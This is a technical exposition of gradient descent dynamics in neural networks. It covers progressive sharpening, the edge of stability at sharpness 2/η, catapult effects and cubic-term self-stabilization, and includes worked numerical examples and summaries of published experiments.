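Suppose the sharpness rises by 0.03 per step. The oscillation grows to 1.5 times its original size after 50 steps, 4.5 times after 100, and about 900 times after 215, when the sharpness is only 206.

The other reason is that the loss depends on the square of the amplitude. An oscillation of amplitude x along a direction with curvature 200 adds 100x² to the loss. An amplitude of 0.001 adds 0.0001, which is too small to notice on a loss curve, but an amplitude of 0.1 adds 1.

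In the Vision Transformer run of *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, which became unstable in the same way, the sharpness then dropped back below 2/η and the oscillation shrank. A quadratic model rebuilt at the new weights predicts the shrinking, but no quadratic model predicts the drop in sharpness, because its curvature is constant. (Later sections take up the drop and what follows it.)

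### Agreement with gradient flow

Another test of the model compares gradient descent with gradient flow, the continuous path that gradient descent approaches as its steps shrink to zero. The comparison measures time as the number of steps multiplied by the step size η, so 100 steps at η = 0.01 and 50 steps at η = 0.02 both reach time 1.

On a quadratic, one step of gradient descent multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ, while gradient flow multiplies it by e^(−ηλ) over the same time. The two factors are almost equal when ηλ is small. At ηλ = 1.5 they are −0.5 and 0.22, but after ten steps both errors are below a thousandth of their starting size. Both methods are then close to the minimum in that direction and move together along the flatter directions. They separate for good only when ηλ exceeds 2, because the error then grows under gradient descent but still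 shrinks under gradient flow.

If a network's loss is close to quadratic over short stretches, gradient descent should follow gradient flow at any step size η until the sharpness reaches 2/η. This prediction is much stronger than the textbook guarantee, which covers only the limit of tiny steps. To test it, Cohen and colleagues computed gradient flow with the Runge-Kutta method, a standard way to solve differential equations numerically, and shortened its steps as the sharpness rose. They then measured the distance between the two paths, using random projections of the weights to save disk space.

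For the tanh network the distance was essentially zero until the sharpness reached 2/η, and it started to grow immediately afterwards. Other networks varied:

| Network and task | Followed gradient flow until the threshold |
|---|---|
| Fully connected and convolutional networks with continuously differentiable components, 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | Yes |
| Similar networks with ReLU, hardtanh or max-pooling, which have kinks | Some did |
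| Tanh network with one hidden layer, toy regression | Yes |
| Two VGG networks and a ResNet (standard image classifiers), all of CIFAR-10 | Yes, despite using ReLU |
| Linear network with 20 layers, synthetic data | No |
| Small Transformer, WikiText-2 text | No |

The last two rows are exceptions to the claim, also made in *Rod Flow* (2026), that gradient flow is an accurate approximation while the sharpness is below 2/η. Kinks cannot explain the exception for the linear network, because its loss is a smooth polynomial. Gradient flow exists there, so the steps must have been too large to follow it. The polynomial has degree 40 in the weights, so its curvature could plausibly change rapidly.

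In both exceptions, the sharpness still rose to about 2/η and stayed near it. Small errors that accumulate from the start of training can move a network away from gradient flow, but the stability of the next steps depends only on the curvature around the current weights. Failing the gradient-flow test is therefore weak evidence against the threshold.

A flow can also include the oscillation. To match gradient descent exactly on a quadratic, it must multiply the error by 1 − ηλ per step, which requires a growth rate of ln(1 − ηλ). This rate is complex when ηλ exceeds 1, because the error then changes sign at each step. *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability* (2023) studies such a flow, which omits derivatives of the loss above second order. The flow closely predicted gradient descent on neural networks, which the paper takes as a sign that the quadratic approximation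 is strong for them. The paper also found that one unstable eigenvector is enough to cause instability. According to *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, however, this flow cannot track the long-term path of gradient descent once training is past the threshold.

### Kinks and batch normalization

In two kinds of network, the sharpness at the current weights is a slightly misleading guide to when instability begins.

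With ReLU or hardtanh activations, Cohen and colleagues sometimes saw the loss begin to oscillate and the sharpness begin to level off slightly before the sharpness reached 2/η. They suggest that the kinks in these activations are responsible. Even a tiny change in the weights can push some units across a kink, which makes the slope of the loss jump. The computed Hessian does not include these jumps, but the total change in slope over a step, which does include them, affects gradient descent. If the jumps add to that change, the loss behaves as though its curvature were higher than the measured sharpness, and the instability comes early. This explanation fits the observations, though Cohen and colleagues did not test it separately.

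Batch normalization causes a different problem. It rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and spread over a batch of examples. When Cohen and colleagues trained convolutional networks with batch normalization at very small step sizes, the sharpness sometimes levelled off below 2/η, where gradient descent should be stable, but the loss did not fall at every step.

The missing curvature was between one set of weights and the next. Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpness at eight evenly spaced points on the line between successive weights and took the maximum, which did rise to 2/η and stay there. The exact one-step formula from the previous section allows for such a case, but a quadratic model built at the start of the step does not capture a peak in the middle. They say they don't know why networks with batch normalization need these intermediate measurements when other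 networks do not.

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* reports all its Hessian eigenvalues at midpoints between successive weights, mostly because this makes the curves slightly cleaner. The curves' essential features stay the same.

The distance over which curvature is measured also matters for a well-known claim about batch normalization. Santurkar and colleagues argued in 2018 that batch normalization makes the loss smoother along the path of training. Part of their evidence was a linear network in which the gradient changed much faster without batch normalization than with it. Cohen and colleagues point out that this change was measured over a distance 30 times as long as the training step. Curvature that far away has no effect on whether the step is stable. When they repeated the measurement over the length of one step, the curvature was about 2/η both with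 and without batch normalization.

### Repeating the switch with other optimizers

The original switch experiment used one small network and plain gradient descent. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* repeats it with full-batch methods that measure steps in other norms. The paper defines a generalized sharpness for each method as the largest value of dᵀHd over all displacements d with norm one in that method's norm. The stability threshold for this sharpness is again 2/η.

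One of the methods is spectral gradient descent, which measures the update to each layer by how much it can stretch an input. The popular optimizer Muon builds on it. The paper's experiments used a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with squared loss, at step sizes of 0.003 and 0.004. Training switched to the frozen model at four different steps. After the switches at steps 200 and 400, before the threshold, the loss on the frozen model closely tracked the real one. After the two later switches, it quickly diverged. The 2021 result was the same, but with a different architecture and update rule.

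The other method, ℓ∞-descent, moves every weight by the same distance, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. In the paper's experiment with a fully connected network, the output on a single test image changed smoothly after a switch to the quadratic model at step 100 and diverged after a switch at step 800. After a switch at step 300, when the generalized sharpness was still below 2/η, the output oscillated with a steady amplitude.

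Plain gradient descent has no such intermediate regime, because its oscillations on a quadratic die out whenever the sharpness is below 2/η. The real network was also oscillating at step 300, so the frozen model reproduced its behavior. The simpler rule that training doesn't oscillate below the threshold fails in this case. The paper proves that its methods converge below the threshold on quadratics whose eigenvalues are all positive, but network Hessians generally don't meet that condition. The paper leaves the cause of the oscillation as an open question.

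All these tests used full batches and small image classifiers. Meterez et al. and Cai et al. have since run the same kind of test on language models, using minibatches and adaptive optimizers. A later section covers their results.

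## Rising curvature and the edge of stability

A frozen quadratic model has constant sharpness, but in real networks sharpness usually rises during training, often by a large factor, until it reaches the stability threshold 2/η. It then stays near the threshold while the loss keeps falling, although the quadratic model predicts divergence there. Cohen and colleagues named the rise progressive sharpening and the regime that follows it the edge of stability.

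### Progressive sharpening

Suppose gradient flow starts at a = b = 0.5 in the toy network from the first section, which has output ab and target 1. The two weights stay equal, and when both are s, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 3s² − 1 and 1 − s². The sharpness, which is the larger of the two, starts at 0.75, dips to 0.5 when s is about 0.71, and climbs to 2 as s approaches 1. A quadratic model fixed at the starting point has a constant sharpness of 0.75, which would allow step sizes up to 2.67 along the top eigenvector, but the real minimum at a = b = 1 is stable only for step sizes below 1.

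Cohen and colleagues saw a similar curve in the small tanh network of the switch experiment. They trained it with squared loss until it classified 99% of its training images correctly, using η = 2/600, which was small enough that the sharpness never reached the threshold. The sharpness dipped briefly at the start and then rose for the rest of the run.

Sharpness rises far more in larger networks. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG network on all of CIFAR-10 along gradient flow, the sharpness rose from about 6 to a peak of 2,227.6. To remain stable for the whole run, gradient descent would need a step size η below 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009. Gradient flow took 14.91 units of time (steps multiplied by η) to reach 99% accuracy, so gradient descent at a stable step size would need at least 16,622 steps. At η = 0.16, gradient descent took 329 steps, about 50 times fewer.

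The stability threshold at η = 0.16 is 12.5. A quadratic model frozen at initialization has a sharpness of about 6, so it predicts that this step size is safely below the limit for the top eigenvector. It does not predict that the curvature along gradient flow will later reach almost 180 times the threshold.

The early dip is usually slight. In a convolutional network with batch normalization and squared loss, however, sharpness was high at initialization, dropped steeply as soon as training began, and never returned to its starting value.

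### Width, depth and data

To study sharpening without interference from instability, Cohen and colleagues trained a series of networks along gradient flow and compared their peak sharpness.

The experiment on width used tanh networks with two hidden layers of 32 to 1,024 units, each trained with cross-entropy on 5,000 images from five random starts. Sharpness rose less in the wider networks. Theory predicts this for networks whose weights are scaled by the NTK parameterization, named after the neural tangent kernel (the matrix JJᵀ built from the network's Jacobian). In the limit of infinite width, the Hessian of such a network stays constant during training. In the experiment, the ratio of peak to initial sharpness approached 1 as these networks got wider. The trend was similar with the standard scaling, though it was unclear whether it continued from 512 to 1,024 units.

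The effect of width may depend on the loss function. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (Yoo, Song and Yun, 2025) compared widths under squared loss and found that the trend may not hold there.

Depth and the amount of training data had clearer effects. Under both loss functions, networks with four hidden layers sharpened more than networks with one, and a network trained on more images sharpened more than the same network trained on fewer. On a small or easy dataset, a shallow or very wide network may hardly sharpen at all. Stable step sizes can then be practical, so the 50-fold penalty for the VGG network does not apply in general.

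### The late fall under cross-entropy

With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually falls again near the end of training. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the curvature of the loss function itself. For two classes, this curvature enters the Gauss-Newton matrix as the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99. Once the network classifies most examples correctly, gradient descent can reduce the loss further just by scaling up the last layer, which pushes p toward 1 and shrinks this factor.

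One test of this explanation used a network trained to tell airplanes from automobiles and measured the top eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix with the factor p(1 − p) left out. That eigenvalue rose throughout training, even while the sharpness fell. The network's output kept getting more sensitive to its weights, but the curvature of the loss function with respect to that output, p(1 − p), shrank fast enough to bring the sharpness down.

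The same factor can also increase the sharpness. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that, for a very small network with logistic loss and suitable starting weights, the sharpness rises at every step until it passes 2/η. The set of active ReLU units doesn't change during this time. The sharpness rises because the margins (the scores in favor of the correct class) move closer to zero, where p is 0.5 and the loss function is most curved.

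### What causes sharpening

Under gradient flow, the sharpness S rises exactly when moving downhill on the loss L also increases S. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) writes this condition as −∇L·∇S > 0. The condition restates the observation that sharpness rises, but doesn't explain why it holds so often. Theories of the edge of stability, including that of Damian and colleagues, tend to assume that it holds.

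Linear networks offer one answer. A linear network has no activation functions, so its output is the input multiplied by one weight matrix per layer. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) shows that with two layers, under an assumption about the data, the largest tangent-kernel eigenvalue is

‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where ‖W‖ is the most that a weight matrix can stretch a vector. For squared loss this is also the largest Gauss-Newton eigenvalue, and it approximates the sharpness better and better as training proceeds. In the toy network it is a² + b². The formula suggests why the sharpness dips and then rises. At first the weights shrink, as the network unlearns random outputs that don't match the labels. Later they grow, because the outputs have to become larger to fit the labels.

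Agarwala and colleagues showed that sharpening doesn't require a network at all. In their second-order regression models, the output is a quadratic function of the weights, with no layers or activations, and the loss is the squared loss. Take a model with one output and one training example. Let z be the error and M the constant matrix of second derivatives of the output, with eigenvalues ωᵢ. If Jᵢ is the slope of the output along the i-th eigenvector of M, gradient flow gives

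d(Jᵢ²)/dt = −2zωᵢJᵢ²

The top Gauss-Newton eigenvalue is the sum of all the Jᵢ². Each term grows if z and ωᵢ have opposite signs and shrinks if they have the same sign. In the toy network, the error starts at −0.75 and the whole slope lies along an eigenvector with ω = 1, so the top Gauss-Newton eigenvalue grows until the error is zero.

Curvature can grow without a carefully chosen M, even though shrinking parts could cancel growing ones. Agarwala and colleagues studied models with many outputs in which the errors, slopes and second derivatives all start as independent random numbers with mean zero. They proved that, for large models, the top eigenvalue is on average neither rising nor falling at the first instant, but its second derivative in time is positive and proportional to the variance of the initial errors. The eigenvalue therefore tends to bend upward, and more steeply when the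 initial errors are larger. In simulations with 60 outputs and 120 weights, larger initial errors led to higher final curvature, which settled near 2/η when the errors were large enough.

These models are less successful at reproducing a particular network. Agarwala and colleagues expanded the output of a small network to second order at initialization and trained the expansion on two classes of CIFAR-10 images. Its top eigenvalue matched the real network's early on but did not match it during the period of sharpening. An expansion made closer to that period captured the first crossing of the threshold, but soon became inaccurate about the size and timing of the oscillations that followed. So sharpening can occur with a constant M, but a constant M is not enough to predict from initialization how much a real network will sharpen.

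Yoo and colleagues derived a quantity that does predict the amount, at least in a simple case. They studied linear networks with one neuron per layer, trained with squared loss, and defined the difficulty of a dataset as

Q = Σᵢ dᵢ²/σᵢ²

Here σᵢ is the i-th singular value of the matrix of training inputs, which measures how much the inputs vary in the i-th direction. The part of the labels that must be fitted using that direction is dᵢ, and the ratio dᵢ/σᵢ is how far the weights of a plain linear model would have to move to fit it. Difficulty is high when the labels depend on directions in which the inputs barely vary.

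For a two-layer network whose layers are balanced (equal in size, roughly speaking), the sharpness at any perfect fit is at least

(σ₁²√Q + d₁²/√Q)/N

where N is the number of examples and σ₁ the largest singular value. An upper bound has the same first term. When that term dominates, the sharpness grows with the square root of the difficulty. The difficulty rose with the number of images in the datasets that Yoo and colleagues examined, which fits the effect of dataset size described above. They report that it also helps predict the amount of sharpening in larger fully connected networks with nonlinear activations.

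Even so, they describe the mechanism as poorly understood. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) likewise reports proofs of sharpening for deep linear networks, but no quantitative explanation for realistic nonlinear ones.

### Training at the threshold

The quadratic model describes the onset of instability well, but not what follows. In the run at η = 0.01 described earlier, the loss began falling again after the first spike, though it continued to fluctuate. The sharpness hovered at or just above the threshold for the rest of training.

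Cohen and colleagues found this in a wide range of networks trained with full batches:

| Task | Networks |
|---|---|
| 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 | Eleven fully connected and convolutional networks, with five kinds of activation and two kinds of pooling, each trained with both squared loss and cross-entropy |
| All of CIFAR-10 | A ResNet, and VGG networks with and without batch normalization |
| WikiText-2 text | A small Transformer |
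| Synthetic data | A tanh network with one hidden layer, and deep linear networks |

The gap between the sharpness and 2/η was tiny under squared loss and somewhat larger under cross-entropy, and Cohen and colleagues don't know why. When they trained with momentum, the sharpness levelled off at the threshold for the type of momentum used, Polyak or Nesterov, instead of at 2/η. The quadratic model correctly predicts where the sharpness levels off for each method, even though gradient descent on a fixed quadratic would diverge.

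Kalra and colleagues also observed sharpening in much larger models. They measured curvature by finding the smallest step size at which the next update would raise the loss, and dividing 2 by it. This takes five or six evaluations of the loss and avoids computing Hessian eigenvalues. Using this measure, they found progressive sharpening in saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights.

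Cohen and colleagues tested whether the step size was limiting the sharpness or whether the sharpness had stopped rising near the threshold by coincidence. They trained the tanh network at η = 2/200 until it was at the edge of stability, then cut the step size to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness began to rise at once and stopped only near the new threshold of 300. They repeated the experiment on other architectures. Whatever drives sharpening had still been active at the old threshold, but the instability had been holding it back. Cohen and colleagues compare training at the edge of stability to minimizing the loss while constraining the sharpness to at most 2/η.

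Andreyev and colleagues ran a similar experiment with minibatch training, cutting the step size, reducing the momentum or increasing the batch size partway through. The loss fell immediately, and their minibatch measure of curvature climbed toward a higher plateau. With small batches, the altered run gradually approached one that had used the new settings from the start. At intermediate batch sizes, however, the curvature stayed where it was, because training had already more or less converged. These changes raise the stability threshold, but sharpening resumes only if the network can still learn more from the data.

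For a network that follows gradient flow below the threshold, the sharpness along that flow determines which step sizes lead to the edge of stability. If the initial sharpness is λ₀ and the peak along gradient flow is λpeak, then

- below 2/λpeak, training is stable throughout;
- between 2/λpeak and 2/λ₀, training starts out stable and later reaches the edge of stability;
- above 2/λ₀, training is unstable from the first step.

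For the VGG network, the middle range is about 0.0009 to 0.32. In the top range, progressive sharpening may not appear at all. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports a case where the step size was so large that the sharpness settled below its initial value.

When Yoo and colleagues studied the edge of stability in their one-neuron-per-layer network, they found that more precise arithmetic changed the level at which the sharpness began to drop. In some runs, the loss blew up instead of recovering. They did not establish why, but the quadratic model provides a possible explanation. The oscillation grows from any small error along the top eigenvector. If rounding contributes less error, the oscillation takes longer to become large, and the sharpness can rise further past the threshold in the meantime.

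### The catapult

Training that starts with curvature above the threshold does not always diverge. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, found that the loss can rise sharply for a few steps while the curvature drops, and that training then converges in a flatter region. They call this the catapult effect and explain it with a network simple enough to solve exactly.

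The network is linear with one hidden layer of n units. It has a single training example with input 1 and target 0, so its output is f = v·u/√n, where u and v are the weight vectors of the two layers, and its loss is f²/2. The top Gauss-Newton eigenvalue is

λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n

In this example λ stands for that eigenvalue and not for the sharpness, from which it differs by at most |f|/√n. One gradient descent step replaces u with u − ηfv/√n and v with v − ηfu/√n. Multiplying out the new dot product and the new squared lengths gives

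f′ = f(1 − ηλ + η²f²/n)

λ′ = λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

where the primes mark values after the step. Both equations are exact. If we drop the terms containing f²/n, λ is constant and f is multiplied by 1 − ηλ at every step, as on a quadratic with curvature λ. The full equations add a feedback. As long as ηλ is below 4, every step lowers λ by an amount proportional to f², so the growing oscillation reduces the curvature that makes it grow.

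Take η = 1, n = 100, f = 1 and λ = 3. The stability threshold is 2, so training begins well above it:

| Step | f | λ | Loss | f with λ frozen at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | −1.99 | 2.99 | 1.98 | −2 |
| 2 | 3.88 | 2.95 | 7.53 | 4 |
| 3 | −6.98 | 2.79 | 24.4 | −8 |
| 4 | 9.11 | 2.20 | 41.5 | 16 |
| 5 | −3.40 | 0.71 | 5.77 | −32 |
| 6 | −1.37 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 64 |
| 10 | −0.43 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 1,024 |

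The frozen model, in which λ stays fixed and f doubles in size at every step, is nearly right for the first two steps. By step 4 the loss is 83 times its starting value, and f²/n has reached 0.83, which is no longer negligible. The next step cuts λ from 2.20 to 0.71, well below the threshold, and f shrinks smoothly from then on. λ falls because the weight vectors get shorter, with their combined squared length dropping from 300 to 20 over the ten steps.

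The extra term η²f²/n in the first equation also helps shrink f, which is why f already falls between steps 4 and 5, when λ is still above 2. But the term fades as f shrinks, so it cannot bring the loss to zero by itself. For training to converge, λ has to end up below 2/η.

The second equation also sets an upper limit on the step size. If ηλ starts above 4, each step raises λ, and training diverges. In wide networks the catapult therefore occurs for step sizes between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, where λ₀ is now the initial Gauss-Newton eigenvalue. In the example, this range is 0.67 to 1.33.

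### Catapults in real networks

Lewkowycz and colleagues tested these predicted limits on wide networks trained with squared loss and minibatches, including a fully connected ReLU network on handwritten digits and a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. At learning rates η below 2/λ₀, the tangent-kernel eigenvalue stayed constant. Between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, it fell below 2/η, and the loss rose and came back down in fewer than ten steps. Cohen and colleagues found the least progressive sharpening in very wide networks, which may reconcile their results with the constant curvature below 2/λ₀.

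The upper limit was wrong for ReLU networks, which trained at step sizes up to about 12/λ₀. Lewkowycz and colleagues suggested that ReLU may reduce curvature in a second way. They also left open what happens with cross-entropy loss. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) reported a catapult with logistic loss in linear networks, but only under certain conditions on how separable the two classes are.

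Another of their experiments helps show when local approximations can be trusted. They linearized a network at step 0 and again at step 10, after the catapult. At step sizes above 2/λ₀, the network linearized at step 0 could not follow the real one, but the network linearized at step 10 matched the real network's accuracy for step sizes up to about 4/λ₀. The approximation failed only during the few steps when the curvature was changing quickly.

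To find which part of a network's nonlinearity causes the catapult, Zhu and colleagues replaced the output of a two-layer ReLU network with its second-order expansion at initialization. They trained this model with squared loss and proved that, for a single training example, it converges steadily at step sizes below 2/λ₀, catapults between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, and diverges above 4/λ₀. The second derivatives of the output are constant in this model, so the catapult doesn't require them to change. A network linearized in its weights has no catapult range and diverges at step sizes above 2/λ₀.

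They also trained the expanded network on several examples and found that each direction has its own step-size threshold. In one case, the thresholds for the two leading tangent-kernel eigenvectors were 0.37 and 0.39. Between these values, only the first direction catapulted and only its eigenvalue fell, while above 0.39 both directions catapulted and both eigenvalues fell.

The catapult range does not shrink to nothing as width grows. Within any fixed distance of its starting weights, a wider network is closer to linear, but its weights also travel farther and leave the region in which the linear approximation holds. In the worked example, λ starts to change appreciably once f² is comparable to n. With n = 10,000 instead of 100, f must reach about 100 instead of 10, which takes only three or four more doublings, and the loss peaks higher.

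The worked example cannot reach the edge of stability from below. It is a second-order regression model whose nonzero output eigenvalues ωᵢ are equal in size and opposite in sign. Agarwala and colleagues showed that, with a target of zero, training this model converges only if its curvature falls at every step. They obtained the edge of stability by making the eigenvalues unequal. For a model with eigenvalues 1 and −ε, where ε is small, they proved that suitable starting weights and step sizes lead to a final curvature below 2/η by an amount on the order of ε.

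Cohen and colleagues suggest that the edge of stability can be seen as an endless series of tiny catapults. In the worked example, a single catapult ends the instability for good because nothing pushes λ back up. In most networks, progressive sharpening raises the curvature again and the instability returns. A general loss has no exact equation for λ, so explaining why training recovers from each episode requires the cubic term of the Taylor expansion.

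## How the cubic term restores stability

Damian and colleagues traced the drop in sharpness that restores stability to the cubic term of the Taylor expansion. When the weights oscillate along the top eigenvector, this term pushes them toward lower sharpness, and the push strengthens as the oscillation grows. They call this self-stabilization.

### The extra term in the gradient

Let w̄ be the point where the weights would be if they weren't oscillating, u the top eigenvector there (with length one), and x the displacement along it. The gradient at the displaced weights is

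∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

where S is the sharpness and ∇S is its gradient with respect to the weights. The first two terms are those of the quadratic model, and xSu produces the oscillation. The last term comes from the cubic part of the loss.

Taylor's theorem gives the last term as ½x² times the gradient of uᵀHu, the curvature along u, with u held fixed. At w̄, where this curvature equals the sharpness S, its gradient is also the gradient of S. The top eigenvector u does turn as the weights move, but because its length is fixed, a small turn du is perpendicular to u. The turn therefore changes uᵀHu by 2(du)ᵀHu = 2S(du)ᵀu = 0 to first order. This argument requires the top eigenvalue to be unique.

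The term xSu changes sign whenever x does, so its effects nearly cancel over two steps. The term in x² has the same sign on both sides of the valley, so every descent step moves the weights by an extra −½ηx²∇S. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* points out that this extra movement is a gradient descent step on the sharpness, with step size ½ηx². It is negligible while the oscillation is small, but it grows with the square of the amplitude.

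### Two equations for a cycle

Now fix an expansion point w* at which the sharpness is exactly 2/η. Let x be the displacement from w* along u, and let y = ∇S·(w − w*), which is approximately the sharpness in excess of 2/η. Two constants, both evaluated at w*, describe the forces on y:

α = −∇L·∇S

β = ‖∇S‖²

The constant α measures progressive sharpening, since the ordinary descent step −η∇L raises the sharpness by ηα. The constant β measures self-stabilization, since the extra step −½ηx²∇S lowers the sharpness by ½ηβx². Along u, each step multiplies x by −(1 + ηy), as on a quadratic. Together,

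x′ = −(1 + ηy)x

y′ = y + η(α − βx²/2)

where the primes mark values after the step. The derivation assumes that ∇S is perpendicular to u and that the loss has no curvature along ∇L or ∇S. Damian and colleagues give a loss with three weights for which the equations are exact:

L(x, v, z) = ½(2/η + √β v)x² − (α/√β)v − z

with y = √β v. The weight z rises by η at every step and keeps lowering the loss, whatever x and y are doing. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* extends the same derivation to minibatch training.

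Take η = 0.01, α = 100 and β = 2 × 10⁶, and start at the threshold of 200 with |x| = 10⁻⁴. The sharpness then rises by 1 per step until the oscillation becomes noticeable. A displacement x along a direction with curvature 2/η adds x²/η to the loss. Iterating the two equations gives:

| Step | Sharpness | Size of x | Added loss x²/η | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200.0 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | Progressive sharpening |
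| 20 | 220.0 | 0.0006 | 0.00004 | Blowup |
| 30 | 229.5 | 0.0053 | 0.0028 | Blowup |
| 33 | 231.0 | 0.0117 | 0.014 | Self-stabilization |
| 36 | 226.3 | 0.0258 | 0.067 | Self-stabilization |
| 39 | 196.5 | 0.0437 | 0.19 | Return to stability |
| 42 | 151.7 | 0.0204 | 0.041 | Return to stability |
| 44 | 148.5 | 0.0051 | 0.0026 | Return to stability |
| 96 | 200.1 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Below 10⁻¹⁷ | Progressive sharpening |

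The stage names are those of Damian and colleagues. During progressive sharpening, x is too small to matter and y rises by ηα per step. Blowup is the growth that the quadratic model predicts above the threshold. Self-stabilization begins when |x| exceeds

δ = √(2α/β)

which is 0.01 here, because the cubic push then outweighs progressive sharpening. The sharpness starts to fall, but the oscillation keeps growing until the sharpness is back below 200. Even then |x| is more than four times δ, so the sharpness falls well past the threshold before the oscillation dies down and the cycle can start again.

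The two equations also have a steady state at |x| = δ and y = 0. There the oscillation keeps a constant size and lowers the sharpness exactly as fast as progressive sharpening raises it. In the example, this oscillation adds only 0.01 to the loss.

### A conserved quantity

If x and y change little per step, apart from the sign of x, we can treat the steps as continuous time. The size of x then grows at the rate ηxy, and y changes at the rate η(α − βx²/2). Writing z = βx²/(2α), which is the square of x/δ, Damian and colleagues found that the quantity

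Q = z − ln z − 1 + y²/α

never changes. To check this, note that z grows at the rate 2ηzy. The first part, z − ln z, therefore changes at the rate 2ηy(z − 1), while y²/α changes at the rate 2ηy(1 − z), and the two cancel.

Because Q is constant, the cycle repeats exactly and its starting point determines its extremes. In the example, z starts at 10⁻⁴ and y at 0, so Q is 8.21. When z = 1, the terms in z add up to zero and y peaks at √(αQ), or 28.7, so the sharpness peaks near 229. The oscillation is largest when y returns to 0 at z = 11.7, so |x| peaks near 0.034 and the added loss near 0.12.

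The peak sharpness depends on the starting amplitude only through its logarithm. Starting from |x| = 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁴ raises the peak from 229 to 242. This fits the explanation suggested earlier for the effect of more precise arithmetic in the runs of Yoo and colleagues.

### Growing and shrinking cycles

The table doesn't quite match the continuous approximation. In the iteration, the sharpness peaks at 231 instead of 229, |x| at 0.044 instead of 0.034, and the added loss at 0.19 instead of 0.12. The sharpness differs most at its lowest point, where it is 148 instead of 171. Near the peak, x grows by about 30% per step, and each update of y uses the old value of x, so the feedback lags slightly.

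The effect of the delay accumulates, and by step 96 Q has risen from 8.2 to 34.4. The next cycle peaks at a sharpness of 265, adds about 1.0 to the loss and lowers the sharpness to about 16. The iteration diverges during the cycle after that, so with these numbers the feedback described by the two equations restores stability only twice.

Real networks behave better, and Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, offers a partial explanation. Berthier studies the loss

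½(y + ζx)x² − ε(x + y)

where ε is small and y is now the sharpness itself at the bottom of the valley, x = 0. The new parameter ζ makes the sharpness vary along the top eigenvector as well as along the valley. A formal calculation (not a proof) shows that an energy closely related to Q changes at a rate proportional to 2 − 9ζ². If ζ is zero, as in the two equations above, the cycles grow. If ζ² is above 2/9, they shrink. Put differently, the sharpness has to change at least √2 times as fast along the top eigenvector as it does along the valley.

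The small slope −εx also helps keep the sharpness near the threshold. Without it, x becomes exponentially small between cycles, as at step 96 in the table, and the sharpness climbs far past the threshold before the oscillation is large enough to stop it. In one of Berthier's runs, the correction that followed was so large that training diverged, even though ζ was 1. Berthier conjectures that gradient descent needs some disturbance along the top eigenvector, whether from a slope, noise or rounding errors, to stay near the threshold.

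Berthier also trained a small network on part of CIFAR-10. The fluctuations shrank while one eigenvalue was at the threshold, then settled at a larger size when a second reached it. Berthier derives the equations for the case of several unstable eigenvalues, which Damian and colleagues had left open. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* notes that the motion may be chaotic in that case. The property of network losses that makes the cycles shrink is still unknown.

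### The coupling theorem

The two equations hold only near one expansion point, but a network at the edge of stability keeps moving through weight space. Damian and colleagues therefore compare gradient descent with a reference path called the constrained trajectory. Each step on this path is an ordinary gradient step followed by a projection onto the nearest weights where the sharpness is at most 2/η and the gradient has no component along the top eigenvector.

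On the general version of this path, α and β vary with time, and the loss can be curved along ∇S. The equation for y then becomes a sum over all past pushes. Each later step multiplies the displacement from a past push by I − ηH, so a push along a direction of positive curvature gradually fades. This should act like friction on y, which is a second possible reason for cycles to shrink.

The theorem states that, up to small errors, the real weights are those of the constrained trajectory plus the displacement that these equations predict. For the loss and the sharpness this means

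loss ≈ loss on the constrained trajectory + x²/η

sharpness ≈ 2/η + y + (∇S·u)x

The last term flips sign at every step, which accounts for the rapid flicker in measured sharpness. The errors are small when the unitless number ε = η√α is small. (This ε is not Berthier's.) The theorem requires several conditions:

- α is positive along the constrained trajectory (progressive sharpening).
- Only one eigenvalue is unstable, and the second largest stays below c/η for some constant c less than 2.
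- The fourth derivative of the loss is at most of the order of η times the square of the largest third derivative.
- ∇S is comparable in size to the largest third derivative, and it is reasonably well aligned with −∇L.
- Away from the top eigenvector, the relevant second and third derivatives are small, and so is the most negative eigenvalue.
- The predicted |x| never falls far below δ.
- The number of steps is at most of the order of 1/ε.

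The last two conditions are restrictive. In the worked example, ε is 0.1, so the guarantee covers some constant times ten steps, while a full cycle takes 96. Also, |x| starts at a hundredth of δ and later falls much lower. The theorem covers only part of a cycle, and Damian and colleagues say it doesn't prove convergence.

The cubic analysis suggests why the loss keeps falling over the long run. A descent lemma holds for the constrained trajectory, so the loss along it falls at every step. The loss of gradient descent is higher by a bounded amount, x²/η. The constraint blocks movement in only two directions, u and ∇S, so training can use the large step size in all the others.

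### Tests on networks

Damian and colleagues checked the predictions on three networks trained with squared loss: a three-layer fully connected network and a three-layer convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a two-layer Transformer on SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences labeled positive or negative. In all three, the equations tracked the loss, the sharpness and the distance from the constrained trajectory. Gradient descent moved away from gradient flow at a steady rate but stayed close to the constrained trajectory.

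After a few cycles, |x| settled near δ and y near 0. The distance between gradient descent and the constrained trajectory also approached δ, as expected for a steady oscillation.

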